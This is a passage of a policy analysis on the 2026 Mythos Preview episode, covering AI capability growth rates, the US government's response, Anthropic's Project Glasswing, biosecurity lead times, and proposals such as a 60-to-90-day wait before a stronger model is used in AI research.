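The warning was shorter for Mythos Preview, and officials could easily have misread it. In December 2025, AISI's latest estimate was that the length of task models can complete doubled every 8 months, or grew nearly threefold in a year. By March, the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth in a year. An official who planned with the December estimate would have expected about half as much progress over the following year as one who planned in March.

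Review was better than in 2021 because an outside organisation, METR, tested the model instead of only giving advice. METR still had no power to stop the launch, and it had limited time for its tests.

The biggest difference is reversibility. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. But defenders lost access to Mythos 5 too, and organisations that protect critical infrastructure waited two weeks to get it back. Switching off one company's model also does not remove the capability from the world. In April, observers estimated that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic in building a comparable model.

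### Whether the state reacted too late

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), both fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the US government was unprepared and moved erratically between doing too little and too much. They point out that officials spent the spring discussing strict controls, settled on a voluntary scheme after Silicon Valley objected, and then restricted the models within two weeks.

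Their account of June slightly overstates what the government did. It restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model, but they write that it banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred OpenAI's release. The corrected record still supports the charge of inconsistency, because the government had just disclaimed any new licensing power and then required a licence, for reasons it did not publish.

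Whether the response was late is harder to judge. The White House signed its order 56 days after the announcement, whereas AI companies made their first biosecurity commitments to the White House more than two and a half years after the AlphaFold 2 result. But the sharing scheme was not due until 1 August, 116 days after the announcement. At METR's rate, the length of task that models can complete doubles in about 110 days, so even an unusually fast government response takes about as long as one doubling.

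Leicht and Phillips-Robins also worry that if officials react harshly, and only to dangers they happen to hear of, a company that finds a dangerous biological ability in its next model might hesitate to tell them. This fear is reasonable, because nothing compelled Anthropic to brief the government about Mythos Preview.

Their main concern is that there will be less time to prepare for the next such danger. Software companies could use Mythos Preview to find and patch flaws, and a few weeks' head start may have been enough. Defences against a new disease, such as vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and systems for spotting outbreaks, take much longer to build. A 30-day preview of a model that could help design a pathogen would therefore achieve much less than a preview of one that finds software flaws.

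This argument is right about defenders but says little about how long attackers need. What matters is the difference:

time to spare = time until attackers can act − time defenders need

The practical difficulty of making a weapon, which made AlphaFold 2 fairly safe, is no reason to postpone defences that take years. In an invented example, attackers get a comparable cyber model after 6 months and can use it at once, while defenders need 2 months to patch and so have 4 months to spare. If a biological attacker also waits 6 months for a model but then needs 2 years of laboratory work, and the defences take 5 years, defenders are 2½ years short even though the attacker is much slower. If only 1 year of defensive work remained, they would have 1½ years to spare.

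### The case that adaptation worked

The same months can look like a success. Anthropic noticed a dangerous ability before release, withheld the model from the public and gave it to the people best able to fix the flaws it could find. By the time of the announcement, developers had patched the three flaws that Anthropic described in most detail. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, said that AI models including Mythos Preview had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in less than three weeks.

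On this view, premise 2 is wrong for the measures that mattered. Project Glasswing started on the day the company officially announced the model, so this safeguard had no lag. The government's slow and confused response did little harm because the company had already acted.

On 7 April, however, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities that the model had found were still unpatched. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Goldstein reports a security investor's warning that AI finds flaws faster and faster while people still fix them at human speed. Power plants and water systems are a particular worry, since their operators may go years without updating the software. Goldstein expects attempts to contain such abilities to fail, because leading AI companies typically match one another within months.

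Access was also uneven. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie accept that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but object that one private company decided which infrastructure to defend first. About 50 organisations, most of them large, cannot supply the specialist knowledge needed to check medical devices or industrial controls. Anthropic later widened access, launching a larger three-level programme on 6 October to which qualified security teams can apply.

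The success also depended on Anthropic making a choice that another company might not have made. Its policy is voluntary, and in February 2026 it replaced a firm commitment to pause with one that takes competition into account. A rival could have released a similar model without breaking any licensing rule. The spring of 2026 is therefore good evidence that adaptation can keep up with a jump in cyber capability when the developer is cautious and the flaws are easy to patch, but much weaker evidence that it usually will.

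### Proposals to create time

If safeguards take longer to build than capabilities, people can either build safeguards faster or slow the capabilities. The June executive order creates a little time before a release. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested going much further by requiring developers to prove a model is safe before release, as drug companies must do for drugs. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that strict licensing would hold back innovation. They prefer to start with voluntary reviews by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main source of AI expertise, and to immediately prepare biological defences such as checks on DNA orders.

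They add that rules about releases miss the risks inside a company, which may use a model for months before anyone else does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed that problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026, proposing that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He worries that if each model speeds up work on its successor, the time for testing shrinks as the need for it grows. He also called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training, though he opposes a general pause.

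At METR's rate, the length of task that models can complete grows by roughly 45% to 75% in 60 to 90 days. A wait would only partly stop that growth, since researchers could keep using the previous model. If a company would otherwise start using a much stronger model every six months, the wait would lengthen each cycle to eight or nine months at most, slowing progress by a quarter to a third.

That would be enough time to test a model thoroughly and patch important software. It would also have covered the 56 days the White House took to sign its order, but not the 116 days allowed for setting up the scheme. It is far too short to develop a vaccine or stockpile equipment, unless that work has already begun.

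Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry has shaped to protect its established companies. Anthropic is a market leader and can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor could. With a compulsory wait, Anthropic would also worry less about being overtaken while it tested its own models. Sacks had earlier conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side", so he was not denying that such models can be dangerous.

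The conflict of interest is real, but it does not mean the proposal is wrong. The wait would bind Anthropic too, and the plan is aimed at frontier laboratories, so a small company far from the frontier would have little to fear if the law defined the frontier narrowly. But if the leading companies wrote that definition themselves, Sacks's objection would be hard to answer.

Somebody would also have to verify that a company was waiting, and that its new model was much stronger than the last. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how hard this could be. METR had unusually deep access and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations were also very uncertain how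 to interpret what they had seen. A government inspector could examine such evidence in confidence, although the public would then have to trust the inspector instead of the company.
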